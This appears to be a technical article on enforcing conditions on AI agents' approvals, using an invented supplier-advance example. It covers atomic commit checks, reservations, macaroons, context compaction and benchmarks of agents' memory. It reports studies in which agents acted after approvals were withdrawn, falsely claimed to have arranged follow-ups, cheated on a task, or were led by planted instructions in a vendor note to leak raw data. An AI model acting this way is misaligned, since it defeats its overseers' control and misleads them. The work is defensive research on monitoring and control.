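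A second agent adds less protection when it runs on the same model as the first, a problem Anthropic had with the AI chief executive of its shop. In an invented example, a finance agent wrongly accepts 10 of 100 false receipts. An enforcer that misses one in ten false receipts, with errors unrelated to the finance agent's, would catch nine of those 10. A copy of the finance agent might catch only two or three, because whatever fooled the first agent would probably fool the copy too. Srinivasan and colleagues found that review by agents on the same model didn't reliably close the gap. They didn't test reviewers on a different model, which might have done better.

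Even very different reviewers can miss the same problems. In Anthropic's trial, the testers caught 14.6% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5.2% of those it missed, apparently because some commands looked harmless to both. Multiplying the two miss rates assumes the errors are independent, so it would make the combined check look slightly safer than it was.

According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), the company's mid-level reviews now use three reviewer models and a fourth that combines their findings. Its cheaper reviews had already moved from one agent to several in September, after experiments in which authors addressed 47% more of the high-severity comments per review, at about 8% lower cost. That is a useful gain, but GitHub measured the comments that authors acted on rather than the faults that every reviewer missed, so the result doesn't show how much mixing models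 reduces shared blind spots.

For the advance, the company can avoid most of this problem by using enforcers that aren't language models. The payment program compares account numbers and the treasury program compares balances, so neither can repeat the finance agent's misjudgment of the supplier. But a separate enforcer for every small purchase would cost more than it saved. For a $30 order of printer paper, the finance agent could reasonably do its own check for the receipt.

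## Blocking the act until its conditions hold

The payment program and the treasury program can stop the $40,000 advance only if each checks the right fact at the right moment. If a program reads a balance and then sends money, the balance can change between the two steps.

### The gap between checking and acting

Suppose a reserve account holds $130,000 and has to stay above $100,000. Two agents each ask to withdraw $20,000 at almost the same time. A program checks the first request, calculates that $110,000 would remain, and allows it. Before that transfer goes through, the program checks the second request against the same $130,000 and allows that too. Both transfers go out, leaving $90,000, even though each check was correct for the balance the program read.

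Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 credits of its 10-credit daily limit. Two agents each transfer 1 credit, both pass the check, and the team ends the day at 11. The money comes from different accounts, so a database that checks only for two changes to the same account finds no conflict. Waiting for a human reviewer can make the gap between the check and the transfer much longer, and other payments may use up the budget in the meantime.

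One fix is to process only one request at a time across the whole company, from check to payment. This is safe, but every unrelated payment has to wait, possibly for hours if a person is reviewing the current request. Another fix is to write the budget rule into the payment code, but then the code has to change whenever the rule does. Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, keeps the rules in separate policy files and protects only the facts that a particular rule depends on.

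Each fix has to work at the commit point, the last moment when a system can still stop an act from taking lasting effect. For the advance, that is when the payment program releases the order to the bank. If the program checks the conditions and releases the order in one indivisible (or "atomic") step, nothing can change between the check and the release.

### Which changes should block the act

The simplest check at the commit point blocks the act if anything has changed since the approval, but then even a spelling correction to the supplier's street address would stop the payment.

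Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how often different checks make this mistake. They ran sixteen operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone a role, on a real database and changed the data just before each write. Some changes made the operation unsafe and others were harmless.

| Check | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
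|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Check, then write as a separate step | 45.5% | 0% |
| Refuse if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Refuse if this record's version number has changed | 0% | 80% |
| Test the condition itself during the write | 0% | 0% |

The separate check did no better than no check because the researchers deliberately timed each change to come after it ran. When changes came at random times, the check let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, so a company could test such a check for weeks without noticing the fault.

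Testing the condition itself works best, but only if someone has written the condition in full. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval, and all five got past the test every time. The version check caught three. No check caught the other two, which involved facts stored outside the record.

The reserve balance is also stored outside the payment order. In one of the two missed cases, the condition depended on whether anything still used a file that the agent wanted to delete. Adding that check to the deletion command wasn't enough, because another program could start using the file while the command ran. Requiring both programs to take the same lock before doing anything fixed the problem and added about 0.2 milliseconds. Protecting the reserve this way would require every program that can withdraw money, including the payroll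 software, to take the lock.

The harness should also keep its own record of which version the agent saw. When the check relied on the version number in the agent's request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because models sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version. These were small models, and some made this mistake far more often than others.

The wording of a refusal also affects whether models retry when they shouldn't. When the message included only the version change and a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models tried again in 48.2% of cases where no retry was safe. Naming the failed condition and its current value reduced that to 1.6%.

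### The five parts of a justification

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a general rule for what to check, called commit-time authorization. An act may take effect only if at least one complete, current justification covers it at the commit point. A justification has up to five parts:

| Part | Question at the commit point | For the supplier advance |
|---|---|---|
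| Grant | Is there a live approval for this exact act? | The finance agent hasn't withdrawn its approval |
| Premises | Are the facts behind the approval still true? | The bank's confirmation is at most 7 days old and the reserve is above $100,000 |
| Dependencies | Have the earlier steps finished? | The bank has answered the payment program's query |
| Binding | Does the request match what the approver approved? | The amount, account and order number are the same |
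| Eligibility | May the act still go ahead by this route? | Nobody has cancelled the purchasing agent's task |

Every act needs a grant and a binding. A policy can omit the other parts if they don't apply.

The formula for a valid justification, J, joins eight tests with ∧, which means "and":

Valid(J) = Shape ∧ Trusted ∧ Coherent ∧ Live ∧ Current ∧ Ready ∧ Bound ∧ Eligible

The last five tests are the questions in the table. "Shape" means that J contains every required part exactly once. "Trusted" means that each claim comes from a source entitled to make it, so the bank can vouch for the account but the purchasing agent can't. "Coherent" means that every claim names the same justification. If any test fails, J is invalid.

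However, the act needs only one valid justification. If the finance agent withdraws its approval but the finance director has separately approved the same payment, the payment can still go ahead if the director's approval passes all eight tests.

### Why approvals can't share parts

The coherence test prevents a program from combining two failed justifications into one that appears to pass. In Santos-Grueiro's example, someone gives approval 3 for a change to a support ticket at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. Nobody revokes approval 3, but it was given for version 7.

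| | Is the approval live? | Ticket version | Is that version current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | 7 | No |
| Approval 4 | No | 8 | Yes |
| The two combined | Yes, from approval 3 | 8, from approval 4 | Yes |

A program working through a checklist would look for a live approval and find approval 3, then look for a claim about the current version and find the one that came with approval 4. It would then make the change. Both claims are genuine, but no live approval covers a change to version 8.

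Commit-time authorization requires a single justification to contain every part, whereas the checklist lets the parts come from different justifications. Neither justification here contains every part. If approval 4 became live again, it would pass by itself, but the mixture would still fail.

The same thing could happen to the advance. Suppose the finance agent approves $40,000 for 100 pumps, and the supplier then cuts the order to 80 pumps at the same price. The finance agent approves the new order and later withdraws that approval, but forgets to withdraw the first one. A payment program that applied the first approval to the new order would pay $40,000 for 80 pumps.

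Santos-Grueiro found such mixtures only in constructed cases, so they may be rare in practice. The paper includes a computer-checked proof that every accepted justification contains a live approval given for the current version, provided that the sources are honest, identifiers are unique and the policy requires a premise.

### Faults in released products

Simpler faults have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, all for faults since fixed, from the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent program OpenClaw. In 12 of them, nothing had changed after the approval, but the product did something the approval didn't cover. Cursor, for example, showed the user a command without its arguments, which determine what the command does. In the other five, an approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it. OpenClaw, for example, ran a script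 whose contents had changed since it was approved.

Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and the collection can't show how common such faults are. It does suggest that comparing the approved act with the executed one would catch more of them than looking for later changes would.

### What agents do when an approval disappears

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would respect a withdrawn approval when no program blocked them. Five models worked on 18 tasks under instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of the facts behind it changed. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to check the current status.

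The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with the task complete but unauthorized:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's service refused some of its runs under a cybersecurity rule that also covers harmless work.

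The three stronger models almost always obeyed a notice. Giving them a way to ask was much less reliable, since only GPT regularly used it after the change. Some of the cases in the first column may not be disobedience, because the agents' ordinary tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. Even among those 14, the four models with complete results went ahead without authority between 8 and 13 times.

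A notice can also arrive too late. In 12 of its 15 failures, Qwen sent the final change together with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it. A better model might wait between the two steps, but no model can react to a withdrawal that comes after its last turn.

In a second experiment, agents used the coding-agent toolkit OpenHands to fix old bugs in a software library, test their code and publish it. After the agent had read the approval for the production version, the release service withdrew that approval without telling the agent. GPT, Fable and Sonnet each made four attempts without a check on the approval, and all 12 unauthorized changes reached production. With the check, none did, and all 12 properly approved changes in a separate set of runs went through.

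The failures without protection were inevitable because nothing checked the approval. It is more useful to know that all the unauthorized code passed its tests, so anyone judging the agents by those tests would have counted 12 successes. The agents also responded well when the check blocked them. In the 12 protected runs with a withdrawn approval, they published to a separately approved test area 11 times, as their instructions allowed, and stopped once. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence about the check.

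The check has to be part of the write. Santos-Grueiro ran 12 cases across three small test systems, and the service should have refused all of them. Checking during the write let none through, but rechecking the record just before the write let through nine, including all three in which something changed after the recheck.

### Delay, assumptions and exclusions

CommitGate, the program that selects a justification, typically added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the approval check. It added less than a millisecond on average to the full process, which took about 50 milliseconds. Santos-Grueiro compared it with a simpler program that enforced the same policy, so these figures measure the extra time the general design takes and exclude most of the time spent checking. Even the full 50 milliseconds would be negligible for a payment to a supplier.

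The work lost to refusals may be a bigger problem. When sixteen workers prepared changes to the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the other fifteen out of date. Some agents also lost an approval because an unrelated field in the record had changed. Zheng and colleagues found the same problem with version checks.

The safety guarantee depends on four assumptions. Every route to the act must pass through the check, so the guarantee doesn't cover a payment that an employee makes by logging in to the bank and paying the supplier by hand. The policy must list every relevant fact. If it omits the reserve, the payment can go out with the reserve at zero. The sources must report those facts truthfully, and the check and the act must happen as a single step so that the facts can't change in between. The guarantee doesn't cover information that has already leaked or ensure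 that an authorized task will finish.

### Reserving authority or money

Atomicity is hard to achieve when the approval, the reserve balance and the payment are in different systems. Santos-Grueiro solves this with a single-use reservation. The approval service checks the justification and issues a reservation for one exact act, with an expiry time. The service that performs the act uses up the reservation in the same step, so nobody can use it twice or for anything else.

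A reservation can remain valid after its approval is withdrawn. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at time 10 that expired at time 12. The approver withdrew the approval at time 11, but the reservation still worked until 12. A shorter time limit reduces this risk, but more requests fail because their reservations expire before they can use them, so the limit has to allow for the system's delays. With a limit of 100 milliseconds, almost no requests succeeded when sixteen workers shared one client process, because a typical request took 342 milliseconds to use its reservation. Giving each worker its own process raised the success rate above 95%.

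The treasury program could also place a hold on $100,000 of the reserve, so that any withdrawal that would take the balance below that level fails until the advance settles. This prevents a breach of the continuing condition, whereas monitoring the balance only detects one. But if the account holds $130,000 and payroll is $35,000, the hold would block payroll. Most companies would rather cancel an advance than pay their staff late, so the treasury program should probably monitor the balance and try to cancel the transfer, as its condition record already specifies.

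### Permits that need outside confirmation

An approver can also write conditions into the permission itself. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a digital permit for cloud services that carries its own conditions, known as caveats. The service that issues the permit computes a signature with a secret key, k, and each new caveat changes the signature:

- s₀ = MAC(k, identifier)
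- s₁ = MAC(s₀, first caveat)
- s₂ = MAC(s₁, second caveat)

MAC stands for message authentication code, a function whose result nobody can feasibly forge without the key. Each signature is the key for the next one, and the permit contains only the last signature. The permit's holder can add a third caveat by using s₂ as the key. Removing the second caveat would require s₁, which the holder doesn't have and can't work out from s₂. The issuing service knows k, so it can recompute the chain and detect any tampering.

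For the advance, the payment program would give the finance agent a broad permit to make payments. The finance agent would add caveats limiting the permit to $40,000 and the account ending in 4471, then pass it to the purchasing agent. The payment program can check those caveats against the payment order.

The finance agent could also add a third-party caveat, which makes the permit unusable until an outside party confirms a fact. If the caveat names the bank, the purchasing agent has to get a second macaroon, called a discharge, in which the bank confirms that the account belongs to the supplier. The payment program pays only if it receives both the permit and the discharge. The program doesn't need its own connection to the bank, but the finance agent has to arrange for the bank to issue discharges.

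A discharge can expire within minutes or seconds. Before sending it, the holder's software ties it to the permit for this payment, so a dishonest service that receives it can't use it elsewhere. But the discharge proves only what the bank confirmed at the time of issue. If the condition stops holding before the discharge expires, the payment could still go through. The payment program also has to keep a record of which permits it has already paid, because a macaroon isn't automatically single-use.

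### Checking again or deciding again

A program can reconsider an approval whenever the facts behind it change, not only when someone tries to act on it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that does this and checks again just before the act. In its example, an AI agent may approve insurance claims under $5,000 without a senior reviewer. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The controller stops the payment and sends the claim to a senior reviewer.

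The controller separates the approval, which is a recorded decision, from the allowance, which is current permission to act on it. It stores every fact, rule and authority that the decision used. If a logged event changes one of them, the controller cancels the allowance and decides again. Reversing the change doesn't restore the old allowance.

Suppose the advance leaves at 9:00, the reserve drops to $95,000 at noon, a deposit brings it back to $120,000 by 3:00, and the transfer settles at 5:00. Checks at 9:00 and 5:00 would both pass, even though the company broke the condition for three hours. A program that reacts to each change would detect the drop at noon, when the bank might still be able to cancel the transfer.

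Bhadane and colleagues tested the controller on 42 scripted cases. It found all 15 approvals that later became invalid, stopped 14 of the acts, and arranged compensation for the other, which was already under way when the facts changed. A comparison program found none because it was designed never to recheck an approval. The researchers acknowledge that a check at execution could catch many of the same changes, so the test doesn't show that deciding again after each change works better than checking at execution.

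Deciding again also creates more work for people. The controller sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, up from 5, and it held one harmless case in which the amount had changed but stayed within the same limit. The number of new decisions depends on which changes trigger them. In five cases full of irrelevant events, a version that reacted to every change made 74 new decisions, while one that tracked only the facts behind the approval made none.

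The controller can use only the information that reaches its log. If the bank's balance feed is ten minutes late, the controller could allow a payment that a direct query to the bank would have stopped. A check at the commit point is enough for the bank-account condition and is much simpler. The reserve condition also needs monitoring while the transfer is pending.

### Preparing the check in advance

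Final checks can be slow if the program has to wait for an approval service to review the request. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) has the service review the exact request in advance and sign a short-lived, single-use pass. At the time of the action, a local program confirms that the request still matches the pass, checks that the pass hasn't expired, and records it as used.

Wang tested this with 4,800 file uploads to Microsoft's Azure cloud. At each of three load levels, 95% of final checks finished within about 10 or 11 milliseconds when the pass was prepared in advance. When the program asked for approval at the last moment, 95% finished within 25 to 334 milliseconds, depending on the load. But the whole job took longer with prepared passes, averaging 1.6 to 4.3 seconds instead of less than half a second, largely because each pass had to wait for the rest of its batch. Preparing passes therefore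 saves time only if the system would have been waiting anyway.

The faster check can also miss a recent change, because it compares the pass with a local copy of the policy and state, and the two still match if neither reflects the change. The amount and account number for the advance are fixed days ahead, so a pass could cover them, but the program would still need a fresh reading of the reserve. Saving a fraction of a second would hardly matter for that payment, though it might for an agent that makes thousands of routine calls.

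A used pass doesn't prove that the act happened. In one test, Wang stopped the program after it had recorded the pass as used but before it sent the file. The service had no record of an upload, so the test software had to resend the saved request. Limiting a pass to one use also depends on a shared record. When eight processes tried the same pass against one database, only one succeeded, but two separate databases could each have accepted a copy.

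### Duties that fall due after the act

None of these methods can enforce the delivery receipt, because they work by withholding the act and the receipt can exist only afterward.

The payment program can at least refuse the advance if the purchasing agent's receipt for an earlier advance is overdue. A receipt that was due after the earlier payment must then be filed before the next one. This gives the agent a reason to file its receipts as long as it wants more advances, but the rule has no effect on the last advance it requests.

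## Keeping track of conditions across later turns

Between the $40,000 payment on 3 March and the receipt deadline on 17 March, the purchasing agent may handle dozens of other orders. Its harness may shorten the agent's history, start a new session or give order 552 to another agent. A condition the agent accepted at turn 3 can stop having any effect by turn 60, even if nobody waived it.

### How an agent loses a condition

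A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. As long as turn 3 is inside the window, the model can read the condition. By turn 60, though, tens of thousands of words about other orders may surround the condition, and the model may not connect it with what it is doing.

When a conversation nears the model's context limit, most harnesses prompt the model to summarise the work so far, delete the older turns and continue from the summary. Programmers call this compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) counted what the summaries left out. In one test, agents had to recreate an existing program and were forbidden to copy it, use the internet or wrap the original in new code. These three rules appeared only in the first message, so they survived only if every summary repeated them. On average, the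 first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the model was told to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. Some agents cheated, but they began before the first summary, so the lost rules can't explain why they started.

Salle and colleagues also traced 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suspect that a model keeps whatever it needs to continue the task. The purchasing agent can go on buying pumps without the receipt condition, so a summary could easily omit it.

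Where a condition first appeared can also matter. The design in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt and the latest step, and summarizes everything in between. A condition in the original prompt would survive, but one agreed at turn 3 would later survive only if the summary included it.

Summaries can also introduce errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary lists the next step as sending the movie list, and the agent sends every title it found, including some the friend didn't want. After compaction, the agent can't distinguish established facts from plans the summariser made up.

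A new session begins with whatever the harness loads, which often includes notes the agent wrote for itself. In *OptionWorld*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that misread a rejected request as an instruction to wait for another record. It saved this misreading in its notes and was still waiting days later.

### Handoffs between agents

When one agent hands work to another, the next agent can still mention a condition but no longer treat it as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vendor summary that nobody may send until a security review approves it. A reviewing agent notices that the approval is missing. The handoff note describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline, and the next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but asks to send the summary anyway.

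The researchers ran 1,296 such episodes, and the reviewing agent had correctly spotted the problem in all of them. The next agent never chose a forbidden action when the note to it carried the original condition unchanged, but it chose one 60.8% of the time when the note left the missing approval for it to sort out.

Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 damaged notes by adding four facts: that the action must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what the agent may do instead. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a separate test, adding only the stop label also reduced the rate to zero, while adding only the missing prerequisite left it at 73.4%. A handoff for the bank-account condition should therefore include "do not pay yet" as well as "confirmation outstanding".

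These rates come from invented office tasks in which the next agent had instructions not to let mere caveats stop it. Telling that agent to check for authorization cut forbidden actions to 1.6%. This protects one action but doesn't repair the note, so any later agent that reads it still gets the weakened condition.

### Remembering to act

Psychologists distinguish retrospective memory (recalling something when asked) from prospective memory (remembering to do something at the right time). If the accounts manager asks on 17 March whether order 552 needs a receipt, the purchasing agent only has to find the answer, but if nobody asks, the agent has to notice the date, connect it with the condition and file the receipt.

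An AI agent can't keep track of a condition after its turn ends unless something starts another turn. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that promise to follow up later when they have no way to. With no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open-weight models promised an impossible follow-up, or falsely claimed to have arranged one, in 45.9% of responses. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, although it also judged every response, including its own.

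Giving the models a scheduling tool didn't fully solve the problem. The small models failed to use it for 7.6% of the promises that required it, and GPT-6.1 Sol failed to use it for 1.2%. If the purchasing agent replies "I'll file the receipt in two weeks", the finance agent should disregard the promise until a program has set a timer.

### PM-Bench and its simulated week

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests prospective memory with a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, an agent reads a short scene, chooses an everyday activity and decides whether any earlier task is now due. It might have to take asthma medication at 21:00, or book an appointment when a slot opens in an online portal. The agent sees the clock and the portal only when it checks them. Later messages cancel, move or change some tasks, and the list of possible actions includes decoys.

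The score, called Set-F1, is:

Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of due actions the agent took, FP the number it took that weren't due, and FN the number of due actions it missed. Suppose ten actions are due and an agent takes eight of them, plus four that aren't due. Its score is 16 / (16 + 4 + 2), or about 73%. An agent can't get a high score by doing everything on the list, because needless actions count against it as much as missed ones.

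In the paper's results tables, the highest score of any run is 79.1%, by GPT-5.4 in a setup where models could choose to switch on periodic reminders. The abstract gives the best score as 65.1% and attributes it to an agent running on GPT-5.4, but that figure is the average for eight models in the same setup.

| Setup | Average score | Needless actions, all models | Tasks from an earlier day completed |
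|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60.0% | 199 | 44.6% |
| To-do ledger | 62.8% | 134 | 37.5% |
| Optional reminders | 65.1% | 178 | 50.0% |
| Reminders every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 32.1% |
| Reminders every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 35.7% |

The ledger was a list of pending tasks that the agent kept in the conversation and updated every turn. It reduced needless actions by a third, but the agents completed fewer tasks from earlier days. The reminders were general prompts to consider checking the clock and other sources. When they arrived on a fixed schedule, needless actions more than doubled.

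The advantage of optional reminders depends heavily on one small model, Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. Without that model, the ledger averages 65.0% and optional reminders 64.1%. Each model was run once in each setup, on the same simulated week, so such a small difference could easily be due to chance.

Agents did especially badly on tasks that required them to check something other than the time. No setup completed more than 16.7% of those tasks. Watching for a receipt to arrive in a filing system is one such task, which is a good reason to have the filing system notify the harness.

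### TriggerBench and the cost of false alarms

In PM-Bench, the agent learns in advance what it will have to do. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on a fact that the user mentions only in passing. For example, a user might mention putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talk about other things, and then announce that they have arrived. The assistant should remind them about the cello without being asked. The benchmark has 1,265 such tasks and 440 direct questions about the same conversations, such as where the cello is.

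GPT-4o answered at least 98% of direct questions about the fact correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). But the rate at which it used the fact to give an unprompted warning fell from more than 90% in the shortest conversations to less than 40% in the longest.

GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, did much better at giving warnings but often gave them when it shouldn't have:

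| Situation | Correct at about 2,500 tokens | Correct at 40,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The user needs a warning | 98.2% | 92.6% |
| The user needs a warning but also asks for something else | 91.6% | 78.3% |
| The problem is already solved, so the model should stay silent | 43.9% | 39.8% |

In the shorter conversations, GPT-5.2 gave a warning in 56% of the cases where none was needed, so its 98% score partly reflects a tendency to warn regardless of the facts. GPT-4o had the opposite tendency. It was correct in 62.9% of the cases that needed a warning and 82.7% of those that didn't. If an agent keeps asking for receipts that are already on file, the accounts manager will soon start ignoring its messages.

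The wording of the original remark made a large difference. GPT-4.1 gave 57.4% of the needed warnings about things like the cello when the user only mentioned the fact, and 100% when the user also asked for a heads-up. At 40,000 tokens, the figures were 31.5% and 80.6%. The finance agent should therefore write "file the receipt by 17 March" instead of "company policy requires receipts".

### Results on later systems

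Newer models have since replaced those tested in PM-Bench and TriggerBench, and researchers have built better memory systems. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a list of pending intentions, checks new events against it, and removes a one-time intention once the agent has acted on it. On PM-Bench, the system raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 52.2% to 76.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 45.6% to 73.2%. In these runs, it also received feedback from the benchmark after each simulated day, which a company's agent wouldn't normally get. Both models are also now out of date.

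One case shows why searching past notes isn't enough. A user planned to call an insurance desk at a certain time and later cancelled the plan. Two ordinary memory systems proposed the call too early because a related subject had come up, and one proposed it again after the cancellation. The new system waited, then dropped the plan when the user cancelled.

Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, moved more of this work out of the model. Their system stores each intention outside the model as a record with a trigger, an action and a status, and ordinary code manages the status. With this system, DeepSeek-Chat's score rose from 67.7% to 82.9%. It had missed four of the seven tasks carried over from an earlier day but missed none with the store. Six systems that retrieve old notes by similarity scored between 46.5% and 58.3%, worse than having no memory system.

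Zhao and Wu present their results as an advance on the 65.1% from PM-Bench, an average that includes several small models. GPT-5.4's 79.1% is a fairer comparison for their best score. The improvement in DeepSeek-Chat is better evidence that the store helps, because the model stayed the same.

OptionWorld tested newer systems, including Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra, on a harder task. Over 60 simulated days, an assistant had to find problems in someone's affairs, such as an insurer wrongly listing a premium as unpaid, and resolve them before a deadline. Astra succeeded in 61.6% of cases and Fable in 36.1%, but Astra ran in different software, which may explain some of the gap.

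Missing information explains only part of the failures. In 49.5% of them, the assistant had obtained all the main facts before the deadline. Reminders restarted some stalled tasks, but their remaining steps still finished too late. A reminder for the delivery receipt should therefore arrive early enough for the warehouse to count the pumps and sign.

An agent can check the date and still use it incorrectly. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), which covers 940 responses, agents reliably checked the clock after a pause but often described past appointments as still to come. The harness can avoid this by calculating that something is "two days overdue" itself.

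### A series of permitted steps that breaks a condition

An agent can also break a condition through several steps that each look acceptable. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor.

1. The agent reads the invoices, as the task requires.
2. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, which lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`.
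3. The agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. It has permission to use the sending tool, and the user has approved the recipient.

A program that checks only the third step will allow it, because the file name and recipient don't show what the file contains. The condition still applies, but checking it requires a history of the file.

The monitoring program that Hossain and colleagues built keeps such a history. It records tool calls as they happen and doesn't rely on the agent's own account. When the agent creates a file z from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the monitor applies this rule:

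L(z) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

L(z) is the set of sources behind file z, so a new file inherits the sources of everything that went into it. Even a genuine summary has the raw rows among its sources, so L(z) alone can't show whether the agent broke the condition. The monitor also has to consider how the agent derived the file.

The approval screen in their user study uses this history. A sentence on the screen, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", connects the restriction to the transfer, and reviewers can open the events behind it. But when a violation depended on a chain of steps, people using this screen wrongly approved 7 of 30 requests, the same number as people reading a plain log.

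The monitor was more effective when it could block actions itself. Across two small models, unauthorized effects fell from 110 to 13 in 240 runs with planted instructions, while completed tasks fell from 214 to 206 in 240 harmless runs. In a separate test, the monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. It caught 16 without its memory of those steps, and 51 when some events were missing from its log. The harness should therefore keep this history outside the conversation so that compaction can't delete it.

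### Storing, reloading and handing over conditions

Condition records belong outside the conversation for the same reason. The harness, or a program connected to it, can then follow this procedure:

1. Save every condition record in a database before releasing the approval. The agent can read the records, but only the enforcer's program can mark a condition as met.
2. Set a timer for each deadline as soon as the date is known, and an earlier one if the agent will need time to act.
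3. Reload the open conditions whenever the agent resumes, whether after compaction, a restart or a new session. Insert their exact wording into the model's input, along with the time remaining, and leave out conditions that somebody has met or waived.
4. At a handoff, give the next agent the records themselves instead of a description, and don't release the first agent until the next one's harness has loaded them.

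*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists what delegation has to preserve, including authority, constraints, deadlines and the right to revoke. To file the receipt, the new agent needs permission to file documents under order 552. The program also has to record the new agent as the one responsible, or the accounts manager will chase the wrong agent.

Reloading the conditions uses some of the context window each time the agent resumes. Three records for one payment are negligible, but an agent with hundreds of open orders should load only the conditions for its current task and any that are due soon, and leave the rest to the timers.

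### The delivery receipt from day to day

Ordinary timers can disappear when a program crashes. Temporal, a company that makes software for long-running processes, offers durable timers that survive such disruptions. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* shows a workflow that pauses until a person approves an action or a time limit passes. The workflow can wait for days without using computing power, and a message called a signal wakes it. The example concerns an approval, but a company could use the same method to wait for a receipt:

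- On 1 March, the finance agent approves the advance, and the harness saves the three condition records.
- On 3 March, the payment leaves. The payment program enters 17 March as the receipt's due date and starts a workflow that waits for the receipt.
- On 9 March, the purchasing agent's harness compacts its history. The summary omits the receipt, so the harness inserts the condition again from the database.
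- On 11 March, the purchasing agent hands order 552 to a logistics agent. The program transfers the duty, and the new agent's harness loads the record.
- On 13 March, the early timer starts a turn for the logistics agent, with the message that the receipt is due in four days. The agent asks the warehouse to check the delivery.
- On 16 March, the warehouse files a signed receipt for 80 of the 100 pumps, and the filing system sends a signal. The receipt doesn't list every item, so the workflow records 20 pumps as outstanding and continues to wait.
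- On 17 March, a receipt for the other 20 pumps would let the program mark the condition as met. If none arrives by the end of the day, the timer expires, the status becomes "lapsed", and the workflow alerts the accounts manager.

Temporal's example needs a few changes to fit this case. Its workflow stops waiting after any matching decision, but an incomplete receipt should leave the condition open. The new wait must last only until 17 March, because restarting a 14-day timer would give the agent until 30 March. The example also cancels the proposed action when time runs out, which doesn't help once the supplier has been paid.

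The signal should include the order number so a receipt for another order can't close this condition. Temporal's example similarly ignores a decision if its request number doesn't match the pending request.

A durable timer protects only a workflow that has started. If the payment program sends the money and crashes before starting the workflow, no timer will expire on 17 March. A few lines of ordinary code could catch that failure by searching daily for payments with no running workflow and for open conditions past their due date.

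## Checking the evidence that a condition was met

On 17 March, the logistics agent reports that the receipt for the last 20 pumps is on file. The report may be false, because agents sometimes report filings that failed or that they never attempted. Before the accounts manager closes the condition, a person or a program has to check the evidence, and some kinds of evidence are much stronger than others.

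### Five kinds of evidence

The table lists evidence roughly from weakest to strongest. Each cell gives the most that the evidence can prove about a condition on the supplier advance.

| Evidence | Bank account | Reserve | Delivery receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | The purchasing agent claims that someone checked | The treasurer claims that the balance stayed high enough | The agent claims that it filed the receipt |
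| Document from the requester | The supplier owned the account on the date of a forwarded bank letter, if the letter is genuine | The balances on a forwarded statement, if it is genuine | What the supplier claims to have sent, from its delivery note |
| Log | The payment program sent a query and got a reply | The balance at every recorded moment | Somebody filed a document under order 552 at a certain time |
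| Direct reading of the system | The bank's current answer | The balance now, but not an hour ago | The items, quantities and signature on the filed receipt |
| Repeated test | The bank gives the same answer just before payment | No drop lasted longer than the gap between readings | A second count finds the same pumps in the warehouse |

This order works better for the bank account and the receipt than for the reserve. For the reserve, a complete log of the balance is stronger evidence than a single reading at settlement.

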